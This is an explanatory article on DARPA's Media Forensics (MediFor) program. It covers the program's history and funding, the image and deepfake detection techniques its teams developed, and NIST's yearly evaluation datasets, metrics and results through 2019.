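# DARPA's Media Forensics Program (MediFor) and the Automated Detection of Manipulated Images and Video

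## How DARPA set up Media Forensics, 2015–2018

Media Forensics (MediFor) was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2016 to 2020. DARPA paid universities and companies to write software that would check whether someone had altered a photograph or video and give it an integrity score, a number showing how far a viewer can trust it to be unaltered. The program took its name from an existing field, which *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus and Guan, 2020) describes as the scientific study of audio, video and image evidence from investigations and court cases. Fiscus and Guan both worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested MediFor's software each year.

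DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense and does little research of its own. It hires temporary program managers, who pick a problem, secure a budget and pay outside organisations, known as performers, to work on it. David Doermann, who started MediFor, had spent more than 20 years at UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland. In the institute's 2018 profile of him, *Integrating Science with Service*, he recalled that a new manager's badge already shows a leaving date four years away. He arrived at DARPA with several research ideas and called MediFor "the one program I started and pushed all the way through". He directed the teams and controlled the money until his term ended in July 2018, with about two years of MediFor left. Matt Turek then led the program to its end.

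### The problem as DARPA saw it

The US government used to rely on pictures from its own collection systems, so analysts had good reason to trust them. Phones and cheap digital cameras changed that. *MediFor*, DARPA's summary of the program, starts from the premise that people everywhere could now take and share images instantly, and that even unskilled users could alter them in ways that neither the eye nor existing software would easily catch. It describes the playing field as favouring the manipulator. The forensic tools of the time each covered some aspect of the job, but they failed under difficult conditions and could not handle large volumes, and nobody had combined them into one system.

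Much of the work was also manual. Analysts relied on their own background and experience, which made the process "more art than science", according to a DARPA announcement that Route Fifty covered in *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* in September 2015. The article also gives the standard example of what could go wrong. In 2008, Iran released a photograph of what it presented as a missile test, and American newspapers ran it on their front pages before anyone established that it had been doctored in Photoshop.

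The Iranian picture came from a state and fooled the press, but Doermann says the program began because terrorist organisations were releasing more and more pictures and video, and US officials needed to know whether the material was real. He told UMIACS that the government had seen this coming "long before fake news". Route Fifty's *DARPA targets doctored images*, published in the program's first year, fits his account. It describes intelligence agencies that were tracking groups like the Islamic State through social media and had millions of new photographs a day to check.

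### What the software had to find

The oldest manipulations need only an ordinary image editor. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the program's test images by operation, using definitions that apply across the field. In a splice, the editor copies a region from one image, the donor, and pastes it into another. In a clone, the editor pastes the region elsewhere in the same image, for example to make a crowd look larger or to cover something with sky. In a removal, the editor deletes a set of pixels and fills the hole with something plausible, often using a tool that generates texture from the surroundings. People who make these changes usually also crop, resize, blur or adjust the brightness of the image. Each of these steps can be innocent and still remove traces that a forensic tool would look for. Some people also apply anti-forensic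 techniques, which are designed to remove evidence of earlier processing.

Neural networks added another class of fakes. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images. The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real photographs and classifies each as generated or real. Training adjusts the generator whenever the discriminator correctly identifies its images, so its output becomes steadily harder to distinguish from a photograph. A forensic detector does much the same job as the discriminator, so a forger who obtains a good detector can, in principle, train a generator against it. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that a neural network has made or altered to look or sound real. Deepfakes of those years typically swapped one person's face for another's, and GANs produced many but not all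 of them.

MediFor began with a focus on Photoshop and terrorist video, before the word "deepfake" came into use in late 2017. As of 2017, DARPA's plan for fiscal year 2018 covered new editing tools and media degraded by noise or heavy compression. By early 2018, the agency had added synthetic media from generative adversarial techniques to that same year's work. Public descriptions of the program then quickly shifted toward deepfakes. *Statement for the Record* (Doermann, 2019), presented at a June 2019 House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, opened with the old phrase "Seeing is believing" and how the past half-decade had changed its meaning. Four months later, the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2019) described MediFor as one of two DARPA programs devoted to detecting deepfakes, with no indication of its original focus.

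### How to read a detector's score

A detector of the usual kind takes in an image or video and puts out a confidence score, with a higher number meaning that manipulation is more likely. The score alone settles nothing. Someone has to choose a threshold and treat every item that scores above it as manipulated. Two rates follow from that choice:

- detection rate = manipulated items above the threshold ÷ all manipulated items
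- false alarm rate = genuine items above the threshold ÷ all genuine items

Suppose a detector gives four manipulated images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four manipulated images and one of the four genuine ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%. Any threshold low enough to flag all four manipulated images also flags genuine ones.

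The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. In the example, the manipulated image scores higher in 13 of the 16 such pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

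NIST reported the AUC together with the detection rate at the threshold that yields a 5% false alarm rate. Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at that false alarm rate. The second figure matters to an analyst because genuine pictures usually far outnumber doctored ones. If 100 of 10,000 images are manipulated, a detector that catches half of them at a 5% false alarm rate flags 50 fakes and 495 genuine pictures, so roughly nine in ten flags are wrong.

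### The solicitation of 2015

DARPA formally invited research proposals in *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), numbered DARPA-BAA-15-58 and dated 29 September 2015. A broad agency announcement (BAA) describes a problem and asks for research proposals instead of ordering a specified product. DARPA's Information Innovation Office ran the competition, met prospective applicants on 2 October and accepted proposals until noon on 24 November. Any type of organisation could apply, and the winners would work under procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or similar arrangements. DARPA amended the announcement twice in October, the second time to add language on what it called Technical Area 2.

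MediFor divided its work into technical areas. As Fiscus and colleagues describe them, teams in Technical Area 1 built integrity indicators, detectors that each test for a particular kind of evidence. One might check whether the light falls consistently on the faces in a picture, another whether the shadows point the right way. Technical Area 2 covered reasoning over the indicators, which meant combining many partial and sometimes conflicting results into one judgement. Technical Area 3 produced the data for training and testing. The second area depended heavily on the first, since a team cannot learn how much weight to give a detector without running it on examples whose history is known.

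DARPA wanted to combine all this in a single platform that would automatically detect manipulations, describe how they were made, and assess the overall integrity of an image or video, so that an analyst could decide whether to use it. DARPA also wanted the platform to find links between items across large collections, because related pictures can confirm or undermine one another.

DARPA sorted the evidence into three levels, which Turek later explained at an agency colloquium, as GovCIO Media reported in *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*. Digital integrity means that the pixels and the file are consistent with one another. Physical integrity means that the scene obeys the laws of physics. In Turek's example, a boat moving through water should leave the wake of a real boat. Semantic integrity means that the content agrees with information from other sources, such as other pictures of the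 same event or the weather records for that day.

Each detector would give its own integrity score, and fusion algorithms would combine these into one summary score per item. Turek said in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* that this would let users prioritize items with low scores. Using three levels helps because a forger who gets the pixels right may still get the shadows or the weather wrong. According to GovCIO Media, the combination makes a flawless manipulation harder, "if not impossible". But Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher then at Dartmouth College, expected the adversary always to win in the end. He told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, in remarks relayed by Futurism, that successful forensics would make a convincing fake riskier and require more time, effort and skill to produce one.

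### The performers

By July 2018 Doermann oversaw 13 organisations, and the program had more than 100 algorithms. According to UMIACS, the algorithms could together process tens of thousands of images and produce a report. The goal was to process millions at a time, so the problem of scale that DARPA had set out in 2015 was still unsolved at the handover.

Purdue University led one of the larger teams, with Edward Delp, an electrical engineer, as principal investigator. Purdue's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* lists the other six universities: Notre Dame, New York University and the University of Southern California in the United States, Siena and the Politecnico di Milano in Italy, and Campinas in Brazil. The team's assignment ranged from checking the integrity of single images to what its members called multimedia phylogeny, which means reconstructing how a picture was derived from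 earlier ones. Delp thought that the existing methods were "little pieces" and that joining them into one system was itself a real problem. Mauro Barni of Siena said in Purdue's *System Might Detect Doctored Images and Videos for the Military* (2016) that nobody had a satisfactory way to withstand an informed adversary who sets out to deceive the analysis.

The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute worked with the University of Naples. On a slide about the state of the art, DARPA (2019) jointly credited them with a neural network that extracts noise fingerprints from images. GRIP, the Naples research group, calls its MediFor project DiSPARITY and says it covers splices, clones, genuine images reused in a misleading context, and deepfakes.

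The remaining teams are easiest to identify from the program's last evaluation, in 2020. Fiscus and colleagues list 15 team names for the image tests, representing eight lead organisations: Purdue, the Information Sciences Institute, Kitware, the University of Maryland, SRI, Honeywell, Mayachitra and Binghamton. Kitware, a software company, appears both alone and paired with Berkeley, Columbia and the University at Albany. New York University entered video detectors under its own name. This list may not match Doermann's 13 from two years earlier.

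Other organisations supported the researchers. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, handled the contracts for DARPA. NIST designed and scored the evaluations. PAR Government, a contractor also in Rome, made the manipulated images and videos for the tests, with help from the University of Colorado Denver and others. Data Machines ran the researchers' software on test data, and Next Century built the demonstration system.

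DARPA also planned to buy a finished product, Izitru, a program that tests whether a photograph is unmodified. It gave notice that it intended to pay Fourandsix Technologies about $500,000 for the program, without competitive bidding (DARPA, 2016). Izitru combined six forensic indicators with a database of the metadata signatures of most commercial cameras, and its makers had tested it on millions of images of known origin. The purchase was to include the source code, so the new platform would not have to be built from scratch.

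### The budget

Published figures for the cost of MediFor differ by more than a factor of ten. Route Fifty called it a "four-year, $4.4 million" initiative, but that sum was the Purdue team's grant. Purdue University announced the grant in August 2016 and described its team as one of several on the project. PAR Government's contract alone was worth $7.2 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Par Government Systems to help DARPA authenticate intelligence images and video* (2016).

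The larger figure comes from Futurism, which reported in 2018, citing the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, that DARPA had spent $68 million on digital forensics in two years. DARPA budgeted $17.0 million for MediFor in fiscal year 2016, $22.5 million in 2017 and $28.9 million in 2018, a total of $68.4 million. The press figure is probably this total, and the "two years" probably counts from mid-2016, when the first contracts began. DARPA later lowered the 2017 amount to $19.1 million, which reduces the three-year total to about $65 million.

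DARPA requested another $23.0 million for fiscal year 2019. It attributed the drop from the year before to development winding down and a shift toward testing whether the techniques would be useful to the government bodies due to take them over. That request brought the total to about $88 million, not including any money for the program's final year.

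## How the detection methods worked, 2016–2020

Suppose someone cuts a politician out of a portrait, pastes him into a photograph of a rally and posts the result with a caption giving a place and date. Each of MediFor's three levels of integrity offers a way to detect the splice. Software can look for a break in the camera noise, for light that falls differently on the politician than on the crowd, or for a conflict between the picture and other records of that day.

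Most of the research focused on analyzing pixels. In *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, a survey partly funded by DARPA, Verdoliva (2020) described digital methods as far more widespread than physical ones, because skilled forgers were increasingly getting shadows and perspective right.

### The sensor fingerprint

Small manufacturing flaws make some elements of a camera's sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others. The pattern stays the same in every picture the camera takes. Researchers call it photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), or the sensor fingerprint. Kirchner and Johnson (2020), in *SPN-CNN*, a paper from the MediFor performer Kitware, give the standard model:

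image = scene + scene × fingerprint + noise

The fingerprint is a grid with one small number for each pixel. Where that number is 0.01, the pixel comes out 1% too bright in every photograph. The error is proportional to the brightness of the scene, so it nearly vanishes in dark areas. The last term is random noise, which changes from shot to shot.

To estimate the fingerprint, an analyst needs many photographs from the same camera. A denoising filter makes a smooth copy of each one, and subtracting the copy from the original leaves a residual that contains the noise and the fingerprint. The analyst then combines the residuals pixel by pixel:

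fingerprint ≈ sum of (residual × image) ÷ sum of (image²)

The random noise largely cancels out and the fingerprint remains. To test a new photograph, the software extracts its residual and correlates it with the fingerprint. A correlation above a chosen threshold means that this camera took the picture. To find a splice, the software repeats the test in a small window, usually 64 × 64 pixels, that slides across the image. The politician was photographed with another camera, so the correlation should drop to about zero in that area.

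In practice the signal is very weak. When Kirchner and Johnson applied the conventional filter to patches from ten phones and tablets, the median correlation with the correct fingerprint was between 0.024 and 0.071, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation can be even lower in dark or heavily textured areas that have not been manipulated. Software therefore predicts how strong the correlation should be in each window and flags windows where it is much weaker than predicted.

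Kirchner and Johnson replaced the filter with a neural network trained to reproduce a camera's known fingerprint from a single photograph. On 55 manipulated images from one Nikon camera, the AUC for distinguishing altered pixels from genuine ones rose from 0.75 to 0.82. However, they recommended training a separate network for every camera.

The larger limitation is that the analyst needs the camera or many of its pictures. Phones also correct lens distortion and stabilize the image, which moves pixels out of line with the fingerprint. A forger can also remove a fingerprint or insert one from a different device. *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (2024) calls the technique an operational success and cites a 2009 benchmark on a million images, but *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020) challenges the assumption that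 no two cameras share a fingerprint.

### Noiseprint

The Naples group wanted a detector that would work on a picture from an unknown camera. In *Noiseprint*, Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018) looked for traces of the camera model instead of the individual device. A sensor element typically records only one colour, so the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring elements. It then adjusts and compresses the picture. Each model carries out these steps in its own way, which leaves faint repeating patterns in the picture.

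Nobody knows what a model's ideal pattern looks like, so there is no correct answer to train a network on. Cozzolino and Verdoliva trained theirs by comparison:

1. They started from a denoising network, which already outputs the noise in a picture and discards most of the scene.
2. They fed it batches of 200 small patches in groups of four. The patches in a group came from the same camera and the same position in the frame.
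3. They measured the squared distance between the network's outputs for every pair of patches.
4. They adjusted the network to bring outputs from the same group closer together and push the others apart.

If d(i,j) is the distance between the outputs for patches i and j, the training procedure converts distances into probabilities:

p(i,j) = exp(−d(i,j)) ÷ sum of exp(−d(i,k)) over all other patches k

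The loss for patch i is −log of the total probability assigned to the other three patches in its group, so it is zero when that total is 1. The scene varies within a group, so the network lowers the loss by suppressing the scene and keeping the camera's trace. Position matters because the traces repeat on a grid. A region moved within one picture usually no longer aligns with the grid around it, so the method can reveal clones as well as splices.

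The trained network turns any photograph into a map of these traces, called a noiseprint. A second algorithm sorts the parts of the map into two groups by their statistics and marks where the smaller group lies. In the rally picture, the politician would show up as a patch whose texture differs from the rest of the map.

Across nine datasets, Noiseprint's average MCC for marking the altered region was 0.403, the best of 15 methods. The runner-up, Splicebuster, reached 0.365 using the same localization algorithm on a simpler noise residual, so the difference comes from Noiseprint's network. Noiseprint scored 0.758 on a set of large splices in uncompressed images, but between 0.292 and 0.387 on the five sets that NIST had built for MediFor. Every method's score was inflated because the scoring used whichever threshold gave the best result, which an analyst cannot do with a new picture.

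Noiseprint can also use reference photographs when they are available. In *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Cozzolino and Verdoliva compared it with the sensor fingerprint on 300 spliced images, using 200 reference photographs per camera. Noiseprint had a pixel-level AUC of 0.967, against 0.876 for the fingerprint. Even with a single reference photograph, it outperformed the fingerprint with 200. But it cannot fully replace the fingerprint. In a small test with two cameras of each of three models, Cozzolino and Verdoliva always identified the model with Noiseprint but identified the correct device only 62% of the time, against 70% with the sensor fingerprint. DARPA supported both papers, and Doermann suggested the name "noiseprint".

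### The two-stream detector

A careless splice often leaves visible signs, such as a hard edge or unnatural contrast, that a detector that analyzes only noise will miss. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Rich Features for Image Manipulation Detection*, adapted a network that normally finds objects in photographs to find altered regions. MediFor funded this University of Maryland detector.

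The network has two streams. The first receives the colour image and proposes rectangles that may contain a manipulation. The second receives a noise image, which three fixed filters produce by estimating each pixel from its neighbours and keeping the difference between the estimate and the real value. For each proposed rectangle, the network multiplies the features from the two streams together so that it can learn which visible signs and noise signs tend to occur in the same place. It then classifies the rectangle as altered or genuine.

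Existing collections of manipulated images were too small for training. Zhou and colleagues made about 42,000 pairs of altered and genuine images by automatically pasting objects from one photograph into another, then fine-tuned the network on standard datasets. The network reached a pixel-level AUC of 0.937 on NIST's 2016 dataset, compared with 0.857 for the colour stream and 0.881 for the noise stream alone. Clones were the hardest to identify because a region copied within one picture has noise that matches its surroundings.

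The 0.937 may be unreliable. That dataset contains four versions of each spliced photograph, and Verdoliva warns that several papers, which she does not name, split it carelessly, so that parts of the same images appeared in both training and testing. Zhou and colleagues split the set into 404 training images and 160 test images, in line with earlier work. Their AUC of 0.858 on another dataset, which they used only for testing, is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar pictures, although that dataset's splices are crude and uncompressed.

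### Compression and resizing

Compression and resizing easily damage all these digital traces. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, compresses an image by dividing it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounding off fine detail in each. Resizing computes new pixels from the old ones. Social networks routinely compress and resize uploaded pictures.

Compression and resizing weaken some detection methods more than others. Verdoliva shows examples in which methods based on JPEG artefacts correctly mark a clone and a splice, but fail after the image is resaved at quality 90 out of 100 or shrunk by a tenth. Methods based on noise patterns hold up better. The Maryland detector's F1 score, which balances missed pixels against false alarms, fell only from 0.722 to about 0.68 after either heavy compression or a reduction to half size. Unfamiliar data can reduce accuracy more than compression does.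 The survey reports that detectors trained on one dataset sometimes drop to nearly 50% accuracy on an unrelated one, which is no better than guessing.

### Light, shadows and weather

The main advantage of physical checks is that resaving a photograph does not change the direction of its shadows. The standard techniques for checking lighting and shadows predate MediFor, and Hany Farid helped develop both.

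The lighting check relies on the fact that a matte surface looks brightest where it faces the light. Software fits a rough three-dimensional shape to a face to estimate which way each patch of skin points, then uses the shading to estimate the direction and strength of the light. It does the same for a second face and compares the results. If a politician lit from the right by a studio lamp has been pasted into a crowd lit from the left by the sun, the two estimates will differ. The check needs at least two faces that should share the same light, and it can go wrong when one person is standing under a tree or next to a bright wall.

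Another test checks whether the shadows in a photograph are consistent with a single light source. An analyst draws a line from a point on each shadow through the point on the object that cast it. With one light source, all the lines must meet at the light's position in the plane of the picture, which often lies outside the frame, or run parallel if that position is infinitely far away. Analysts can rarely match a shadow to an exact point on the object, so in practice they draw a wedge of possible lines for each shadow and check whether any one position falls within every wedge. If none does, the shadows cannot all belong to the same scene. A forger who paints in a shadow by eye can easily fail this test, because people are poor judges of whether shadows are consistent.

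In Turek's example of a semantic check, a neural network infers the weather from the image, and the software compares it with the weather recorded for the claimed place and time. If a photograph shows a rally under a clear sky but the records show rain all afternoon, the image may have been altered, or it may be a genuine photograph with a false date, which the check is also meant to catch. The check needs a claimed place and time, but social networks usually remove the metadata that records them, and a forger can rewrite it, so the caption is often the only source for the claim.

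### Tracing a picture to its sources

The most persuasive evidence against the rally photograph would be the original without the politician, which provenance analysis is meant to find. The Notre Dame and Campinas members of Purdue's team published a complete three-stage procedure in 2018 as *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*.

**Retrieval.** The software indexes every picture in a large collection by small distinctive details, such as corners and spots, and then looks up the details of the suspect photograph. If a politician has been pasted into a photograph of a public square, most of the results will be pictures of the square, because the background fills most of the frame. A further search concentrates on the parts that those results do not match, which helps to find the portrait the politician was taken from.

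The software compares each pair of retrieved pictures by looking for shared details whose positions fit a consistent shift, rotation or change of scale. This discards chance resemblances and measures how much content the two pictures share.

The software links the most closely related pictures into a provenance graph. To decide which of two linked pictures came from the other, it can transform each to resemble the other and compare the results. Editing tends to destroy information, so transforming the original into the copy usually gives a closer match than the reverse.

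In the finished graph, arrows would run from both the rally scene and the portrait to the fake. The method works only if the sources are in the collection. Verdoliva notes that people can usually find both versions of a well-known fake online, but that the original can't be retrieved if a forger films new footage and keeps the original private.

### Blinking and facial movement

Deepfakes spread after MediFor was under way, and one of the first detectors for them relied on blinking. A resting adult blinks about 17 times a minute, but Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) noticed in *In Ictu Oculi* that the people in fake videos hardly blinked. The generators learned faces from photographs, and they rarely produced closed eyes because people seldom publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut.

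The detector finds the face in each frame, rotates and scales it so that the eyes are level, and crops out each eye. One neural network extracts features from the crop. A second estimates whether the eye is open or closed, using information from earlier frames to help when a single frame is ambiguous. A long stretch without a blink suggests that the video is fake.

Li and colleagues reported a score of 0.99 for telling open eyes from closed ones in real videos, against 0.98 for a network that examined each frame separately. The test set had only ten videos. The team also made 49 deepfakes but published no detection rate for them. Verizon's *Media Forensics* gives Lyu's own figure of 95%.

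MediFor probably supported the work, although the paper names no funder. Lyu's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a $448,000 MediFor grant for 2016 to 2020, under the same contract number as Kitware's fingerprint paper. Knight (2018), in *US Dept of Defense Created Tool To Catch Deep Fakes*, also presented the blink clue as a product of the Defense Department's program.

Detecting fake videos by their lack of realistic blinking was unlikely to work for long. Li and colleagues predicted that forgers would add realistic blinks by using more training data or editing the videos afterward, and the University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society* (2023) confirms that generated videos no longer had this flaw by then.

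In 2019, Shruti Agarwal, Farid and colleagues introduced a method that learns how a particular person moves, a clue that is harder to copy. Software tracks facial expressions and head movements in genuine footage and calculates how strongly each pair of movements is correlated. For example, one speaker might habitually tilt their head when they frown. The software then fits a boundary around the values from genuine clips and treats a new clip that falls outside it as suspect. A face swap puts the target's face on someone else's movements, so it can fail this test even if every frame looks perfect. Verdoliva points out that the method needs a large and varied collection of videos of each person. It is therefore much more practical for a head of state than for a private citizen.

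Other teams trained large networks on real and fake videos. In results that Verdoliva reproduces, a very deep network was 99.6% accurate on uncompressed deepfakes and 94.3% accurate on heavily compressed ones, while the accuracy of a method with hand-designed features fell from 99.0% to 65.6%. But the test used the same kinds of fakes as the training data, and a real analyst cannot count on that match.

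### From many scores to one

An analyst who ran all these tools on the rally photograph would get a heat map, separate assessments of the shadows and the weather, and perhaps a graph. The survey describes three points at which software can combine such results into one score. It can merge the features that the detectors extract, as the Maryland network does with its two streams, but this becomes unmanageable with as many tools as MediFor had. It can count each detector's decision as a vote, but this discards information about how close each decision was. The usual compromise is to combine the detectors' scores.

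A simplified calculation shows how that could work. Suppose one picture in 100 is manipulated, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the noise detector gives the rally photograph a score ten times as common among manipulated pictures as among genuine ones, and the shadow check gives a result five times as common. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the odds become 1 × 10 × 5 to 99, or about one chance in three that the picture is a fake, compared with about one in 11 from the noise score alone and one in 21 from the shadow check alone.

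The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that the detectors are independent. Noiseprint and the Maryland noise stream both analyze noise, so if both flag the same region, the second flag adds less evidence than the multiplication implies. A worse problem is that many detectors do not apply to many pictures. A clone detector has nothing to find in a splice, so its low score is not evidence that the picture is genuine. The lighting check needs two faces, the sensor fingerprint needs a known camera, and the weather check needs a date. A check that does not apply should multiply the odds by one. Software that counts it as evidence of authenticity will clear fakes that another detector has caught.

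Dempster–Shafer theory is one way to combine evidence from several detectors. It allows part of a detector's weight to be assigned to uncertainty, and it can account for how reliable each detector is and whether two of them are compatible. In experiments that Verdoliva cites, this approach beat every individual tool. It also beat fusion by machine learning when the training data did not closely resemble the test data, as is normal in forensics.

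DARPA's public accounts of MediFor do not specify which method the final platform used. They give no formula for the integrity score, no weights for the three levels and no rule for detectors that do not apply. They also leave unclear whether a score such as 0.3 was meant as a probability or only as a way to rank pictures. Turek's comparison of such tools to spam filters, which GovCIO Media reported, fits ranking better, since a filter only has to flag items that deserve a closer look.

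## The test datasets and the yearly evaluations, 2016–2020

NIST could measure detection rates only on pictures whose history it knew. Paying people to label photographs from the web, as most computer vision researchers do, does not work for manipulation, because even a forensics expert often cannot tell whether someone has altered a picture, let alone list the steps in order. Most collections of known fakes made before MediFor were small or covered a single kind of edit. A set that Columbia University released in 2004, for example, has 180 spliced colour images and about 900 small greyscale ones. Work on a new collection therefore began in the summer of 2015, and from 2017 its editors recorded each alteration as they made it.

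### Manipulation journals

Members of the data team took the original photographs and videos with cameras they had available. Professional editors at PAR Government and the University of Colorado Denver then altered them. Guan, Delgado and colleagues (2021) explain in *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets* that NIST deliberately kept these editors apart from the teams building detectors. Those teams could give advice but not supply test images, because otherwise they might have tested their software on simplified fakes or on edits they already knew it could find.

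The editors used PAR Government's Journaling Tool, which saved a copy of the picture after every step and recorded the operation, the software and its settings, the purpose of the edit and a mask of the changed pixels. The result is a manipulation journal, a graph that runs from the original photograph through each intermediate version to the finished fake, with a side branch wherever part of a donor image was spliced in. The tool also checked that each step made only one kind of change. A careless crop, for example, can shift the remaining pixels and force the software to recompute them, which leaves traces of resizing in an image that the journal would list as only cropped.

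Human editing is slow and expensive, and the number of possible fakes is enormous. Fiscus and colleagues calculated that testing 70 operations at two strengths, with 125 examples of each, would take 17,500 images. But editors combine operations. The editing sequences in the 2019 journals averaged about four steps, and covering every sequence of that length would take six billion images.

NIST and PAR Government therefore used software to add to the human work. An extended journal starts from a human one and adds automatic variations, such as the same finished fake saved at six levels of compression. In an automatic journal, a program makes all the edits to an untouched photograph, in a planned or random series. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) report in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* that 30% of the journal material in the main 2018 image test was human, 31% extended and 39% automatic.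 Some teams' detectors did much better on the machine-made fakes than on the human ones, others did the reverse, and the best team led on all three types.

By early 2019 the collection held 176,000 images and 11,000 videos of known origin, along with more than 100,000 manipulated images and 4,000 manipulated videos. Another 35 million images and 300,000 video clips came from the web, mainly to serve as clutter in search tests. The manipulated images came from about 5,000 journals, so on average 20 of them share a history, and they are less varied than 100,000 unrelated images would be.

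### What NIST asked the software to do

The yearly test began in 2017 as the Nimble Challenge and became the Media Forensics Challenge in 2018. Its central task was detecting manipulated images and video. In the splice task, the software received two images and had to decide whether one contained part of the other. In camera verification, it had to decide whether a given camera had taken a picture, and in event verification, whether a picture came from a particular hurricane, air show or marathon.

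For localization, NIST compared the region that the software marked with the mask from the journal. Every pixel falls into one of four groups: altered and marked (TP), altered but missed (FN), genuine but marked (FP), or genuine and left alone (TN). The Matthews correlation coefficient combines the four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The same formula works for video, with stretches of time in place of pixels. Suppose an editor altered four frames of a 16-frame clip, and the software marks six frames, two of them correctly. Then TP is 2, FP is 4, FN is 2 and TN is 8, so the MCC is 8 ÷ √2880, or about 0.15. The software's accuracy is 10 out of 16, but software that marked nothing would get 12 out of 16, so accuracy is a poor measure when most of the picture or video is genuine. NIST gives an output with nothing marked an MCC of 0.

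An average MCC can obscure which edits a tool detects well. In one test image, the editor removed a truck and then cloned a first-floor window. One system's output scored 0.196 against both edits together, but 0.521 against the clone alone. Scoring one type of edit alone, which NIST called selective scoring, ignores the regions that other operations changed. In a starker example from Guan and colleagues, the editor cloned a beach umbrella and spliced in a polar bear. The output scored 0.541 overall, 0.713 on the umbrella and 0 on the bear.

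The remaining tasks concerned provenance. In provenance filtering, the software searched a collection of more than a million images for relatives of a test picture. The measure was recall:

recall = related images retrieved ÷ all related images in the collection

NIST usually counted the 200 or 300 images that the software ranked highest. In graph building, the software also had to work out which picture came from which. NIST compared its provenance graph with the true one from the journal:

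overlap = 2 × (shared images + shared links) ÷ (images and links in the true graph + images and links in the submitted graph)

The true graph for the fake rally photograph has four images (the crowd, the portrait of the politician, the fake and a cropped copy of the fake) and three links between them, for a total of seven items. Suppose the software finds the crowd, the fake and the crop and links them correctly, but misses the portrait and links in an unrelated picture instead. Its graph also has seven items, and shares three images and two links with the true one. The overlap is 2 × 5 ÷ 14, or about 0.71.

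### The results of 2018

Twenty-five teams took part in 2018, though none entered every task. Lee and colleagues identify them only by number. Seventeen entered the image detection task, which used 3,265 manipulated images and 14,156 genuine ones. The best detector had an AUC of 0.83 and caught 47% of the manipulated images at a 5% false alarm rate. The runner-up's AUC was 0.75 and the median was 0.61, so a typical entry was only modestly better than guessing. These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because NIST reported each team's best submission and one team had made 27.

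A detector this good would still be hard to use on its own. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them fake, it would flag 47 fakes and 495 genuine images, so about one flag in 12 would be right. In NIST's test, where nearly a fifth of the images were fakes, about two flags in three were right at the same threshold. The detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate NIST used, to catch the same 47 fakes among the 10,000 images and have half its flags be right.

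Localization was much weaker. The best average MCC was 0.26, even though NIST scored each image at the threshold that gave the software its highest score. The team that led in detection reached only 0.15. Software can detect that an image has been altered from traces spread across the whole frame, but those traces do not help it find the altered object.

Four teams tried to detect manipulated videos, and the best AUC was 0.59. At a 5% false alarm rate, the leading system detected 12% of the manipulated videos.

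Provenance filtering went far better. The top team retrieved 90% of related images within its first 300 results. Its software was good at finding related images but poor at establishing how they were related. Its full provenance graphs had an average overlap of 0.79 for the images but only 0.29 for the links, for a combined 0.57.

The 2018 round also included what Lee and colleagues believed was the first evaluation of GAN detection in media forensics. The highest AUC was 0.79 on images and 0.74 on a small set of 118 videos. NIST advised caution with these numbers because the fakes also contained ordinary edits. In one example, the editor had used a GAN to erase something and had also adjusted the colour balance, so a detector that reacted to the colour adjustment would get credit for finding the GAN. In addition, 126 of the 855 manipulated images contained no GAN edits.

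### Had the detectors improved since 2017?

In NIST's comparison, the best image AUC rose from 0.69 in 2017 to 0.837 in 2018 (Lee and colleagues give the 2018 figure as 0.83), while the best video AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.59. The best localization MCC rose from 0.08 to 0.26, and recall in the first 200 results rose from 0.69 to 0.88.

These scores come from different software tested on different data, so they do not show how much of the change came from better detectors. The 2018 test had four times as many images and covered more operations. Scores on the 2017 data are more informative. The best AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.86 on a large 2017 set, at least part of which NIST had withheld. It also rose from 0.69 to 0.82 on a smaller set of about 4,000 test images after NIST released them with the answers following the 2017 round, but that is weak evidence of better detectors because teams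 could train on those images.

That second rise is decent evidence of real progress, but the teams could learn from the released images how these particular editors worked and which tools they used. A detector can pick up those habits and do well on other fakes by the same editors without improving on fakes from elsewhere.

NIST's main protection against this was the sequestered evaluation. In an open test, performers downloaded the images, ran their own software and sent back the scores. In a sequestered test, they handed over the software, and Data Machines ran it on images the performers had never seen. Sequestered testing began as a trial in 2018 and expanded over the next two years. The 2018 results that Lee and colleagues published all come from the open test.

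### The rounds of 2019 and 2020

The 2019 test contained about 16,000 images and 1,500 videos, and NIST planned to release the scores to participants on 24 May. Fiscus and Guan show the results in year-to-year bar charts without giving the numerical values. The charts include a separate bar for fusion, which NIST tested on sequestered images that year.

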